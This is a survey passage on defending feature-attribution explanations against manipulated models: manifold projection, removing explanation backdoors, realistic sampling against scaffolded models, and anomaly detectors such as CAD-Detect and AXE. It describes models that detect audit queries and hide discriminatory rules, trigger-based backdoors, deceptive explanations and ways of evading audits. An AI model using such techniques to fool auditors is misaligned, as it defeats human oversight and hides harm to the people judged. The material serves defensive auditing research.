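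For images, the researchers had to estimate the tangent directions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found each image's nearest neighbors in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. This failed on CIFAR-10 because even the nearest images were not slight variations of one another. For that dataset, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. Small changes to the code produce small, realistic changes to the image, and the researchers used the directions of the largest changes as the tangent directions. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

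The networks in these tests had been altered so that every heat map would show the number 42. Before projection, their maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to that target, and their accuracy differed from that of the original networks by less than one percentage point. After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike. Anders and colleagues plotted the similarities after projection but gave no summary number. They also report that the projected maps were less noisy and did well on a faithfulness test that removes the highest-scored pixels.

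In tests, the projected maps were still considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones when an adaptive attacker altered the network specifically to falsify them. This held even when the attacker put more than twice as much weight on the false explanation. In theory, an attacker who leaves the outputs unchanged everywhere on the manifold cannot change the projected gradient.

### Limits of projection

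A buyer can check the outputs at only a finite number of points. Suppose the data in the two-feature example lie 0.1 apart along the line. A ripple in the output that is 0.01 high and vanishes at every data point can change the slope at those points by 0.63. Projection would keep this change because it lies along the manifold.

Projection also cannot recover the original model's explanation if the alteration changed the model's behavior on real data. If an altered model computes 3x₁ instead of 2x₁, its projected map is (3, 0), which correctly describes the altered model but not the original. Backdoors also fall outside the theory because an image containing the trigger pattern may not lie on the manifold of clean images.

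The method also depends on trustworthy data. Noppel and Wressnegger say it resists altered models because it computes the projection from the dataset alone. But a supplier who also provides the data can include unrealistic examples that make false directions look realistic. A hospital without the original training images would need its own X-rays, with enough similar ones to estimate the tangent directions.

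Estimating the data manifold becomes harder as images grow. Anders and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best generative models of their type need codes nearly as large as the images. If the estimated manifold has as many dimensions as the image, the projection removes nothing, so any false scores remain.

Projection can change an explanation a great deal even when nobody has manipulated the model. Bordt and colleagues measured the projected gradient's length as a share of the full gradient's length. On their version of MNIST, the share averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Projection would therefore discard about nine-tenths of the gradient's squared length. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients perpendicular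 to the manifold for nearly half of its inputs, so high accuracy does not guarantee a larger share. Adversarial training raised the share to 0.68, so an honest developer who uses it loses less of the gradient to projection.

Projected maps can also look more trustworthy than they are. When Bordt and colleagues split attributions into two parts, participants judged the part along the manifold to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons. But a random combination of tangent directions also looks structured, even though it is unrelated to the model. Bordt and colleagues therefore consider alignment with the manifold necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

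LIME and KernelSHAP have a related weakness because they often query the model at points off the data manifold. Correcting it requires changing the queries instead of projecting the scores.

### Removing explanation backdoors

The trigger for an explanation backdoor can be as simple as a small square in the image. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, proposed a defense that needs neither retraining nor clean training data. It changes batch normalization, a standard component of convolutional networks that rescales each channel of internal values Z:

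Z_out = γ · (Z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

In ordinary use, the mean μ and variance σ² are stored averages from training, γ and β are learned parameters, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kadir and colleagues compared backdoored networks with the originals and found that batch normalization kept the other weights closer to their original values. They concluded that γ and β help to carry the backdoor. Their replacement, channel-wise feature normalization, drops both parameters and computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images:

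Z_out = (Z − μ_batch) / √(σ²_batch + ε)

The supplier's values of γ and β then have no effect on the result.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 images that contain the trigger. Explanation error is the mean squared error relative to the clean network's map. The clean network's accuracy was about 91%.

| What the trigger changes | Explainer | Explanation error, before → after defense | Accuracy, before → after defense |
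|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Grad-CAM | 0.33 → 0.05 | 89% → 85% |
| Explanation only | Gradient map | 0.13 → 0.03 | 82% → 73% |
| Explanation and prediction | Grad-CAM | 0.35 → 0.04 | 10% → 84% |
| Explanation and prediction | Gradient map | 0.21 → 0.03 | 10% → 75% |
| Prediction only | Grad-CAM | 0.02 → 0.03 | 10% → 83% |
| Prediction only | Gradient map | 0.01 → 0.03 | 10% → 41% |

For Grad-CAM, the defense removed most of the explanation error and restored most of the lost accuracy. The network with the explanation-only backdoor kept its 91% accuracy on clean images, and its Grad-CAM error there rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. Training with softplus, tested for comparison, left the backdoors working, which fits the argument that smoothing cannot repair an altered model.

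The defense worked less well for gradient maps. Against an explanation-only backdoor trained with structural similarity instead of squared error, it lowered structural error from 0.50 to 0.41 for gradient maps and from 0.57 to 0.25 for Grad-CAM. On German traffic signs, the defense cut accuracy on triggered images from 80% to 10% in the network whose backdoor falsified only the gradient map. Kadir and colleagues blame the general instability of gradient maps.

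The new normalization also makes each result depend on the other images in the batch. It works best with more than five images at a time, which could be awkward for a clinic that processes X-rays one by one.

Kadir and colleagues considered two ways around the defense. In one, the attacker changed only weights outside the batch normalization layers, and in the other, the attacker built the new normalization into the attack. Both attacks reduced accuracy on clean images to about 12%, which any buyer would notice. However, networks designed without batch normalization could also carry backdoors, and Kadir and colleagues left defending those networks to future work. They also did not test alterations like those of Heo and colleagues, which falsify the explanation of every image.

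Defenses against ordinary backdoors, which change only predictions, might help too. In fine-pruning, the defender alternately removes neurons and retrains the network on clean data. Noppel and Wressnegger expect this to remove explanation backdoors as well, but they are unsure about those that leave the prediction unchanged. One reason for doubt is that such a network already classifies its images correctly, so retraining on correct labels would probably change it little.

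These methods can also damage a model that was never altered. *TARE* (2026) reports tests of eight defenses against ordinary backdoors, each applied to a poisoned network and to a twin that had never been poisoned. All eight lowered the twin's accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 1.0 percentage point in the poisoned network and 0.1 in the twin, but several other defenses lowered the twin's accuracy at least as much as the poisoned network's. A buyer who sanitizes every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore lose some accuracy even when the supplier is honest.

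## Sampling realistic neighbors for LIME and KernelSHAP

A scaffolded model uses a detector to distinguish an explainer's queries from real applicants, and applies its discriminatory rule only to the applicants. Several defenses try to make the queries of LIME and KernelSHAP realistic enough that the detector fails.

Detector errors hurt the attacker in two ways. The model applies its discriminatory rule to any query mistaken for a real applicant, which exposes the rule to the explainer, and it makes a fair decision about any applicant mistaken for a query.

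### How impossible records arise

Suppose an auditor explains a decision about a 52-year-old loan applicant using a 20-year-old as the reference. KernelSHAP combines values from the two records without checking whether they could realistically occur together.

| Record | Age | Years employed | Previous loans | Years since last loan | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 52 | 30 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
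| Reference | 20 | 1 | 0 | None | Yes |
| Query with a new age | 20 | 30 | 4 | 2 | No, the job began before the person was born |
| Query with a new loan count | 52 | 30 | 0 | 2 | No, there was no last loan |
| Query with both loan features new | 52 | 30 | 0 | None | Yes |

Ten of the 14 ways to mix these two records produce an impossible person. LIME has the same problem because it adds random noise to each feature separately.

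An imperfect detector can still hide discrimination. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reran an earlier experiment with detectors of varying quality, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME began to fail at an F1 of about 0.7 and was easy to fool above 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but got worse more gradually. A sampler could therefore protect LIME just by making the detector mediocre, while SHAP needs queries that the detector can hardly distinguish from real data.

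However, the attack is less effective against SHAP. Slack and colleagues found that their scaffolded models for LIME reproduced every discriminatory decision on real data, while those for SHAP reproduced only 75% to 91%, depending on the dataset. This is presumably because SHAP's queries keep some real values, which makes them harder to detect.

### Drawing the samples from a generator

Most tests of these defenses use the three datasets from the original attack. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with race as the sensitive feature. The sensitive feature in German Credit is gender. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities by 100 features, and its sensitive feature is the white share of the population. Each scaffolded model hides a rule that depends only on the sensitive feature behind a harmless rule that depends only on unrelated features. Explainers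 are meant to see the harmless rule, so a correct explanation of the hidden rule ranks the sensitive feature first.

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network called CTGAN. Such a network has two parts that train against each other: a generator that invents records and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The defense has four steps:

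1. Train CTGAN on real records.
2. Give the generator the applicant's categorical values, so that it produces records similar to the applicant's.
3. Discard the records that the discriminator considers unrealistic.
4. Query the model on the remaining records and fit LIME's linear model to the answers.

The discriminator serves as a stand-in for the attacker's detector, and step 3 removes the records most likely to give the explainer away.

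In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tried three other generators in both LIME and SHAP. The most effective was TreeEnsemble, which builds a set of random decision trees from the data. To create a record, it follows a path down a tree and sets each feature it meets on the way. At the end of the path, it can fill in the remaining features from the real records that ended up there. The other two were a variational autoencoder, which rebuilds a record with slight variations, and a network that models the data as a collection of bell curves.

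The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first. For the last column, the attacker trained the detector on samples from the defender's generator. Saito and colleagues' figures include the discriminator filter, and all the SHAP and TreeEnsemble figures are for scaffolded models with one unrelated feature.

| Explainer and generator | Dataset | No defense | Defense, attacker unaware | Defense, attacker has the generator |
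|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with CTGAN | COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84% |
| LIME with CTGAN | German Credit | 0% | 61% | 29% |
| LIME with CTGAN | Communities and Crime | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| LIME with TreeEnsemble | COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME with TreeEnsemble | German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME with TreeEnsemble | Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP with TreeEnsemble | COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
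| SHAP with TreeEnsemble | German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP with TreeEnsemble | Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

For LIME, better sampling worked well on two of the three datasets, even against an attacker who had the generator. The results for SHAP were much weaker. Against such an attacker, SHAP with TreeEnsemble did worse than plain SHAP had done against the standard attack. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest this is because LIME can query complete generated records, whereas SHAP inserts generated values into the applicant's record, and the mixture may still look artificial. The COMPAS result also depended on the attack, with a rate of 50% instead of 20% when the harmless rule used two unrelated features.

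Realistic sampling also reduces how often the scaffolded model discriminates, which ranking rates do not measure. The attacker's detector mistakes some real people for synthetic samples, and the model does not apply its racist rule to them. On COMPAS, a scaffolded model aimed at plain LIME applied the rule to 98% of the defendants in the test set, while one trained against TreeEnsemble samples applied it to 54%. That share fell to 14% if the attacker required 70% certainty that a record was real before discriminating. For SHAP, the shares at the standard threshold were 80% with plain sampling and 43% with TreeEnsemble, so the model in the 20% result above did not apply the rule to most defendants.

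No generator made LIME reliable on Communities and Crime. Many of the dataset's features are shares of the same population, such as the white share and the Asian share, so a high value for one limits the others. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe that their generators failed to capture these dependencies and that the detector learned them. The discriminator filter helped somewhat. When the attacker had the generator, the filter raised the share of explanations with the sensitive feature among the top ten from 11% to 83%, but the feature rarely came first, so an auditor who checked only the top feature for each prediction would usually still have missed it.

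Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older explainer that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without fitting a linear model. IME with its ordinary sampling ranked the sensitive feature first for 77% of COMPAS records and 67% of German Credit records, even when the scaffolded model was built to fool it. The rate was 7.5% on Communities and Crime. TreeEnsemble did not make IME more robust, but in preliminary tests it reduced the number of samples needed by roughly 30% to 50%.

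Better sampling can also change the explanations of models that aren't built to manipulate them. For four ordinary classifiers trained on COMPAS, TreeEnsemble changed SHAP's scores by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 per feature and LIME's by 0.08 to 0.12. These changes don't necessarily make the explanations worse. Saito and colleagues tested whether records that share the features named in an explanation also receive the same prediction, and explanations made with CTGAN's samples did about as well as those made with LIME's usual samples.

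### Giving more weight to similar people

An auditor can also keep the real reference records and use mainly those that resemble the applicant. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, built this idea into Neighborhood SHAP. To estimate the model's output when only a set S of the applicant's features is known, it computes a weighted average over the reference people i:

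v(S) = Σ dᵢ · f(x_S, xᵢ) / Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ²)

Here f(x_S, xᵢ) is the model's output for a record with the applicant's values for the features in S and person i's values for the rest. Dᵢ is the distance between the applicant and person i on the replaced features, and the bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighborhood. With σ = 0.5, a person at a distance of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.85, and one at a distance of 3 gets about 10⁻¹⁶. In the loan example, the 20-year-old would have almost no weight. The model still receives the impossible queries, but its outputs for them barely affect the explanation.

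Detectors trained on the neighborhood samples became less accurate as the bandwidth shrank. The researchers then used σ = 0.5 to explain a scaffolded model's predictions for ten people from COMPAS. The unrelated feature had no effect on the Neighborhood SHAP scores, and race received a larger share of the attribution than under KernelSHAP. The researchers plotted average scores but did not report how often race ranked first, so this result is hard to compare with those for the generators.

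The bandwidth σ also determines whether the scores compare the applicant with similar people or with the whole population. As σ grows, the method turns into KernelSHAP, which uses the whole population. As σ shrinks, the comparison narrows to similar people, and the scores approach zero as σ does. In a bicycle rental dataset, KernelSHAP gave the temperature on one hot day a positive score, because warm days generally bring more rentals. Neighborhood SHAP gave it a negative score, because among very hot days extra heat reduces rentals. Both scores are correct for their comparison group. But if the bandwidth is so small that the applicant's neighbors are all of the same race, the method cannot show the effect of race. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which requires no additional queries.

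### Ruling out impossible records

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLIME, a version of LIME that lets the user write rules for the queries as a logical formula. The software then draws samples almost uniformly from all the records that satisfy the formula. For a dataset of bank customers, one rule is that a customer whom the bank has never contacted cannot have a date of last contact. Another rule, that students are unmarried and under 35, shows a danger of this approach because it excludes some real people.

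To counter scaffolded models, CLIME used only samples that differed in at most h features from each of the three records most similar to the one being explained. In a test of 200 explanations on a version of COMPAS with all features converted to categories, plain LIME never ranked race first. CLIME ranked it first for 60% of the records with h = 2, but with h of 5 or more the unrelated feature almost always came first. For a model without a scaffold, the rankings hardly changed with h, so a large change is a warning sign.

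Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, point out that CLIME needs discrete data and rules written by a domain expert, and that it is unclear how Neighborhood SHAP's explanations compare in quality with those of ordinary SHAP. Their own defense, CAD-Defend, looks for anomalies in the model's outputs instead of changing the sampler.

Researchers have proposed many other sampling methods for LIME. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists some that choose points where the explanation is uncertain and others that estimate how many samples a stable explanation needs. Making an explanation more stable does not by itself expose a scaffolded model.

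### Shapley values on the data manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, changed the definition of the Shapley value itself. Standard Shapley values are marginal, with replacements for missing features drawn from the whole dataset. On-manifold Shapley values are conditional, with replacements drawn only from records that agree with the applicant on the features kept:

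- Marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, X′) over all records X′
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X′) over records X′ with the same values as x for the features in S

In the loan example, a query that keeps 30 years of employment could then take its age value only from people with 30 years of employment.

Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so the researchers developed two ways to estimate the conditional average. One trains a variational autoencoder to fill in the missing features realistically. The other trains a second network g to predict the model's output from the kept features alone, with a placeholder for each missing value. It minimizes the average of

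(f(x) − g(x_S))²

over real records x and random sets S. This error is smallest when g(x_S) equals the conditional average. The second method was more accurate on all four datasets tested. On a dataset about drug use, where ten yes-or-no features made an exact calculation possible, its error was 0.0441, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.0436. The autoencoder's error was 0.0536 and that of marginal sampling was 0.0634.

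The second method also helps an auditor because it runs the model only on complete, real records and gives the records with gaps to g. A scaffolded model's detector would therefore have no artificial queries to find. Frye and colleagues did not test their methods on scaffolded models, COMPAS or German Credit, so there are no ranking rates to compare with the others. An auditor would also have to train a new g for every model.

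The researchers did test a different manipulation, in which a supplier removes sex from the model's formula and reconstructs it from other features that reveal it, such as "husband" or "wife". The decisions stay the same, but the marginal score for sex becomes zero. The researchers trained a network to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, then retrained it to depend less on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. This is expected because two models that agree on all real data have, by definition, the same conditional Shapley values.

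### When an unused feature gets the credit

The main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model never uses. Suppose the model is f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both features average 0 in the data and equal 1 for the person whose prediction is being explained.

| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
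| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ is kept and x₁ is missing. Marginal sampling then draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where its average is 0. Conditional sampling draws x₁ only from people with x₂ = 1, all of whom also have x₁ = 1.

With two features, there are only two orders to average over. The marginal values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

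and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

The feature can receive credit even if it isn't an exact copy. If x₁ and x₂ have the same spread and a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.3, x₂ still gets 0.15. An honest lender whose model ignores gender could therefore see gender receive a score merely because it is correlated with income. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call using conditional values controversial for this reason.

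*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. An engineer who wants to know which column the model uses needs marginal values, because deleting x₂ would change nothing. A regulator may instead want to know whether decisions correlate with gender, even if the model uses only a job title that reveals gender perfectly. Marginal values would give gender a score of zero, while conditional values would give it half the credit. A conditional score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model uses gender.

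Removing the objection requires giving up some of the protection. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ agree on every real record, so an explainer that depends only on behavior on real data must give them the same explanation and cannot reveal which column the model uses. Projection has the same limitation, which is why taxes received a small score in the earlier lending example.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) scores features by how the model's output would change if someone set them to given values. Suppose income determines taxes. If the model reads only income, changing taxes would not affect its output, so income gets all the credit. If it reads only taxes, changing income would also change taxes, so the two share the credit. But the auditor has to know which feature causes the other. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies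 the model's output by the probability of the record, so impossible records contribute nothing. It guarantees a feature a score of zero only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on that feature, so a feature the model ignores can still receive credit if it is a copy of one the model uses.

### What remains exposed

All these defenses depend on how well the auditor can describe real data, and a poor generator can be worse than none. On German Credit, LIME with the variational autoencoder never ranked gender first, whichever generator the attacker had used. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that badly chosen settings were the cause and advise trying several generators. An auditor would need to build scaffolded models to compare them, because output that looks realistic to a person can still be easy for a detector to recognize.

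Realistic neighbors are harder to sample from small datasets. In German Credit, few applicants match on more than a handful of features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions. If only one person in the data matches the applicant on the features held fixed, the conditional average is the model's output for that person.

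The tests are also simpler than most audits. Their hidden rules use one feature, whereas a real lender's model might combine gender with income and credit history. Gender could then affect many decisions without ranking first, so a high detection rate here does not guarantee that an auditor would notice subtler discrimination.

Realistic sampling does not help if the audited company chooses the data. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that a biased selection of reference records can lower a sensitive feature's SHAP score without any change to the model, and that the selection can escape detection. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. Inspectors would still need to draw the reference sample themselves and check that the company had handed over all the records.

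## Detecting models that treat an explainer's queries differently

Realistic sampling is meant to keep a scaffolded model from detecting an explainer's queries. An auditor can also let the model detect them and look for the resulting change in its behavior. Carmichael and Scheirer took this approach, building CAD-Detect to flag models that are probably scaffolded and CAD-Defend to recover correct explanations from them. Both tools use KNN-CAD, which scores how unusual each of the model's answers is.

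In this setting, the auditor can send records to the model but receives only the final decision, such as "good risk", not a probability. The auditor also has a set of real records, which the company probably did not use for training, and the synthetic queries that LIME or KernelSHAP generates from them. The company doesn't know when the audit takes place or which explainer the auditor uses.

### Scoring how unusual an answer is

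KNN-CAD is short for "k-nearest neighbors conditional anomaly detector". It looks for answers that are odd for a particular record, even if they are common overall. The auditor first sends the real records to the model and saves the answers. KNN-CAD then scores a new query in four steps:

1. Find the k real records closest to the query (15 in the tests).
2. Split them into those that received the same answer as the query and those that received the other answer.
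3. Take the distance to the farthest record in each group, d_same and d_other.
4. Compute the score, d_other / (d_other + d_same).

An empty group counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 if all the neighbors received the same answer as the query and 0 if none did. Suppose the farthest "good risk" neighbor is at a distance of 4 and the farthest "bad risk" neighbor is at 6. The score is 6/10 = 0.6 if the model classifies the new applicant as a good risk and 4/10 = 0.4 if it classifies the applicant as a bad risk.

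The neighbors' labels are the model's own answers, not the true loan outcomes, so a model does not look suspicious merely because it is inaccurate. A scaffolded model does look suspicious, for example on COMPAS, where the hidden rule depends only on race and the harmless rule ignores it. A synthetic defendant surrounded by real defendants of the same race would often get a different answer from theirs and receive a low score.

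### Comparing real and synthetic queries

One low score proves little, so CAD-Detect compares many. It fits KNN-CAD to nine-tenths of the auditor's records, generates synthetic queries from the remaining tenth, and scores both those real records and the queries. It then measures the area A under the cumulative distribution of each set of scores and raises an alarm if

Δ = A_synthetic − A_real ≥ τ

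where τ is a threshold. Because the scores run from 0 to 1, the area is one minus the average score. Δ is therefore essentially the average score on real records minus the average score on synthetic ones. A model whose decisions are hard to predict everywhere would score low on both, and the difference would stay small.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested CAD-Detect on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime. The table shows the average Δ over ten runs for a model that applies the discriminatory rule openly and for a scaffolded model with one harmless feature.

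| Dataset | LIME, open model | LIME, scaffolded model | SHAP, open model | SHAP, scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold from just above 0 to 0.12 separates all the scaffolded models from the open ones. With LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is about as wide as the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.01 for both the open COMPAS model and the scaffolded Communities and Crime model. If results are normally distributed around these averages, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the open model in roughly three runs out of ten and miss the scaffolded one about as often.

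Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that SHAP is easier to defend because its queries are more realistic. An open model treats them much like real records, so its Δ stays near zero. Realistic queries are also harder for the company to detect. Its detector distinguished real from synthetic records with a balanced accuracy of 99% against LIME but only 71% to 85% against SHAP. SHAP's advantage varies by dataset. On Communities and Crime, the gap between the open and scaffolded models was about four times as wide for SHAP as for LIME, but on COMPAS it was only slightly wider.

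### Explaining from the queries that pass

CAD-Defend uses the same scores to repair the explanation. It generates the explainer's usual queries, discards those that score below a threshold (0.75 in the tests), and draws replacements until it has enough. LIME or SHAP then fits its linear model to the remaining queries, on which the model being explained presumably behaved as it does on real people's data.

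The researchers measured the result by correlating each explanation's ranking of the features with an ideal ranking that puts the features the model really uses first. The correlation is well below 1 even for open models, partly because the ideal ranking ties all the unused features and an explainer usually does not, so the open model's correlation is a more useful baseline than 1. The scaffolded models in the table again have one harmless feature.

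| Explainer | Dataset | Open model | Open model, CAD-Defend | Scaffolded model | Scaffolded model, CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | COMPAS | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| SHAP | German Credit | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

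CAD-Defend recovered nearly all of the lost fidelity. The largest gain came on Communities and Crime with two harmless features, where SHAP's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.30. With one harmless feature on the same dataset, the defense moved the sensitive feature up only to second place in LIME's explanations. However, filtering lowered LIME's correlation for the open model on that dataset from 0.21 to 0.16.

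### Checking an explanation against real records only

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) introduces AXE, a newer detector that uses no synthetic queries. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions in different ways. AXE is based on the idea that the features an explanation ranks highest should be enough to predict the model's decision. It takes the top n features of an explanation, finds the real records most similar to the one being explained on those features alone, and predicts the decision from the decisions those records received. The quality score for a set of explanations is the share of decisions that AXE predicts correctly.

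Suppose a lender's model approves men and rejects women, but LIME attributes its decisions to loan size. Applicants with similar loans will have received both approvals and rejections, so loan size predicts the decisions poorly, while gender predicts them almost perfectly. This check uses no synthetic queries, so a scaffolded model cannot influence it by answering such queries differently.

Rawal and colleagues tested ten scaffolded models on the same three datasets. AXE scored explanations that named the sensitive feature between 0.96 and 1.00 and those that named a harmless one between 0.68 and 0.77, so the correct explanation scored higher every time. Two older quality measures, which change feature values and track the output, gave the wrong result in half of their comparisons. The scaffolds distorted their results in the same way that they distort those of LIME and SHAP.

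The test was easy because the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand and, as in the tests of realistic sampling, each hidden rule used a single feature. Like conditional Shapley values, AXE cannot distinguish gender from a job title that reveals it perfectly.

### Patterns across many explanations

CAD-Detect assumes that the auditor runs the explainer, but often the company runs it and supplies the explanation with its decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color and gives each an acceptable excuse. They proved that a customer cannot verify a single explanation, because the company can always construct a harmless one that fits the decision. Lies can be detected only by finding contradictions between several cases.

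Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, worked out when such contradictions must appear. If two inputs differ in only one feature and receive different decisions, that feature mattered, so an explanation that gives it no weight is false. This would be the case if two loan applicants were identical except for gender and only the man was approved. A dataset may contain no such pair, though a larger one is more likely to. They also proved that some lies are undetectable without outside knowledge. For example, someone who has never seen a cat or a dog could not detect a system that consistently swaps the two labels and gives matching explanations.

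They then tested detectors on Grad-CAM explanations of two text classifiers, one for film reviews and one for scientific abstracts. The deceptive explanations either left out certain words or multiplied every score by a random factor between 1 − k and 1 + k. With labeled examples of truthful and deceptive explanations to learn from, a neural network rarely exceeded 60% accuracy on very slight deceptions, where guessing would achieve 50%. On stronger ones it exceeded 90%. Labeled examples are hard to obtain, so the researchers also proposed the ConsistencyChecker, which needs none:

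1. Train 35 reference networks to imitate the company's decisions.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM explanation from each one and average them, which gives a mean score m for each word.
3. Measure how far each network's explanations lie from the mean, using the average squared difference.
4. Do the same for the company's explanations and flag them if they are an outlier.

Small deceptions disappear in the ordinary variation between networks. If the true score is a, the expected squared difference between the company's score and the mean is

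(a − m)² + a²k²/3

The first term comes from differences between networks and the second from the deception. With a = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the first term is 0.010. The second is 0.003 for k = 0.2 and 0.053 for k = 0.8. This fits the results on film reviews, where the method detected every deceptive model at k = 0.8 but missed at least one at lower values. It detected omitted words more reliably, even when there were few of them. Omitting one important word is easier to detect than omitting two words that are half as important, because the differences are squared.

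The auditor also has to guess roughly what kind of network the company uses. When the reference networks were more varied, their explanations differed more and deception was harder to detect. People also detect deception poorly. In Schneider and colleagues' study of 140 crowdworkers, mentioned in the first section, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the model had classified a review correctly. Their average agreement was 3.74 with truthful explanations and 3.58 in the deceptive condition.

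### False alarms on honest models

An honest model can also behave differently on synthetic queries. For example, a decision tree that approves everyone with more than ten years of employment would approve an impossible 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the nearest real applicants were young people the tree rejected, KNN-CAD would give that approval a low score, even though the tree applied the same rule to everyone. Neural networks can be even less predictable away from their training data.

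*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes defeat devices, a term from vehicle-emissions law, from models that merely perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. A defeat device must recognize a test, secretly change its behavior in response, and thereby get a better result than it would in ordinary use. CAD-Detect measures only whether the answers differ, not why, so its alarm gives an auditor reason to investigate but does not prove deceit.

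It is hard to tell from the published tests how often honest models would be flagged. The open models of Carmichael and Scheirer were all one-feature rules, which are as predictable on impossible records as on real ones. Even so, Δ reached 0.11 with LIME, so a more complex honest model could plausibly exceed the threshold of 0.12. An auditor could estimate the risk by training several ordinary models on the same records and calculating Δ for each, and then set a separate threshold for each dataset. The gap for LIME was 0.19 on COMPAS, which would leave room for some erratic behavior, but only 0.03 on Communities and Crime, which would leave almost none.

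Tests of surrogate models, simple models that a company offers to explain a complex one, have a similar problem. One test checks whether the surrogate imitates the original less well for some groups of people than for others. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference, even if the company is honest.

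### What queries alone cannot reveal

Queries cost money, and a sudden increase in them can alert the company. With its usual 5,000 samples per record, LIME would need about three million queries to explain a tenth of the COMPAS defendants. CAD-Detect needs far fewer, since its results on COMPAS became steady after about 1,000 synthetic queries. KNN-CAD worked almost as well with a tenth of the real records. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend sending queries slowly and mixing queries about different people, so that the company does not notice a series of near-identical applicants.

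They did not test models that switch behavior only occasionally. Δ is an average, so a COMPAS model that switched for a fifth of SHAP's queries would raise it from −0.02 to about 0.02, instead of 0.20. The model's other answers would reveal the discriminatory rule to SHAP, so this is a poor way to falsify an explanation. Audits that count decisions are more vulnerable. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that changing two answers out of 400 can hide a disparity of one percentage point between groups. Auditors can include check queries whose correct answers they already know, but if 40 of the 400 were checks, two randomly placed changes would both avoid them about 81% of the time.

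*Crushing the Evidence* (2026) reports that CAD-Detect reliably flags scaffolded models, but it also presents a framework for evading audits that rely on explanations.

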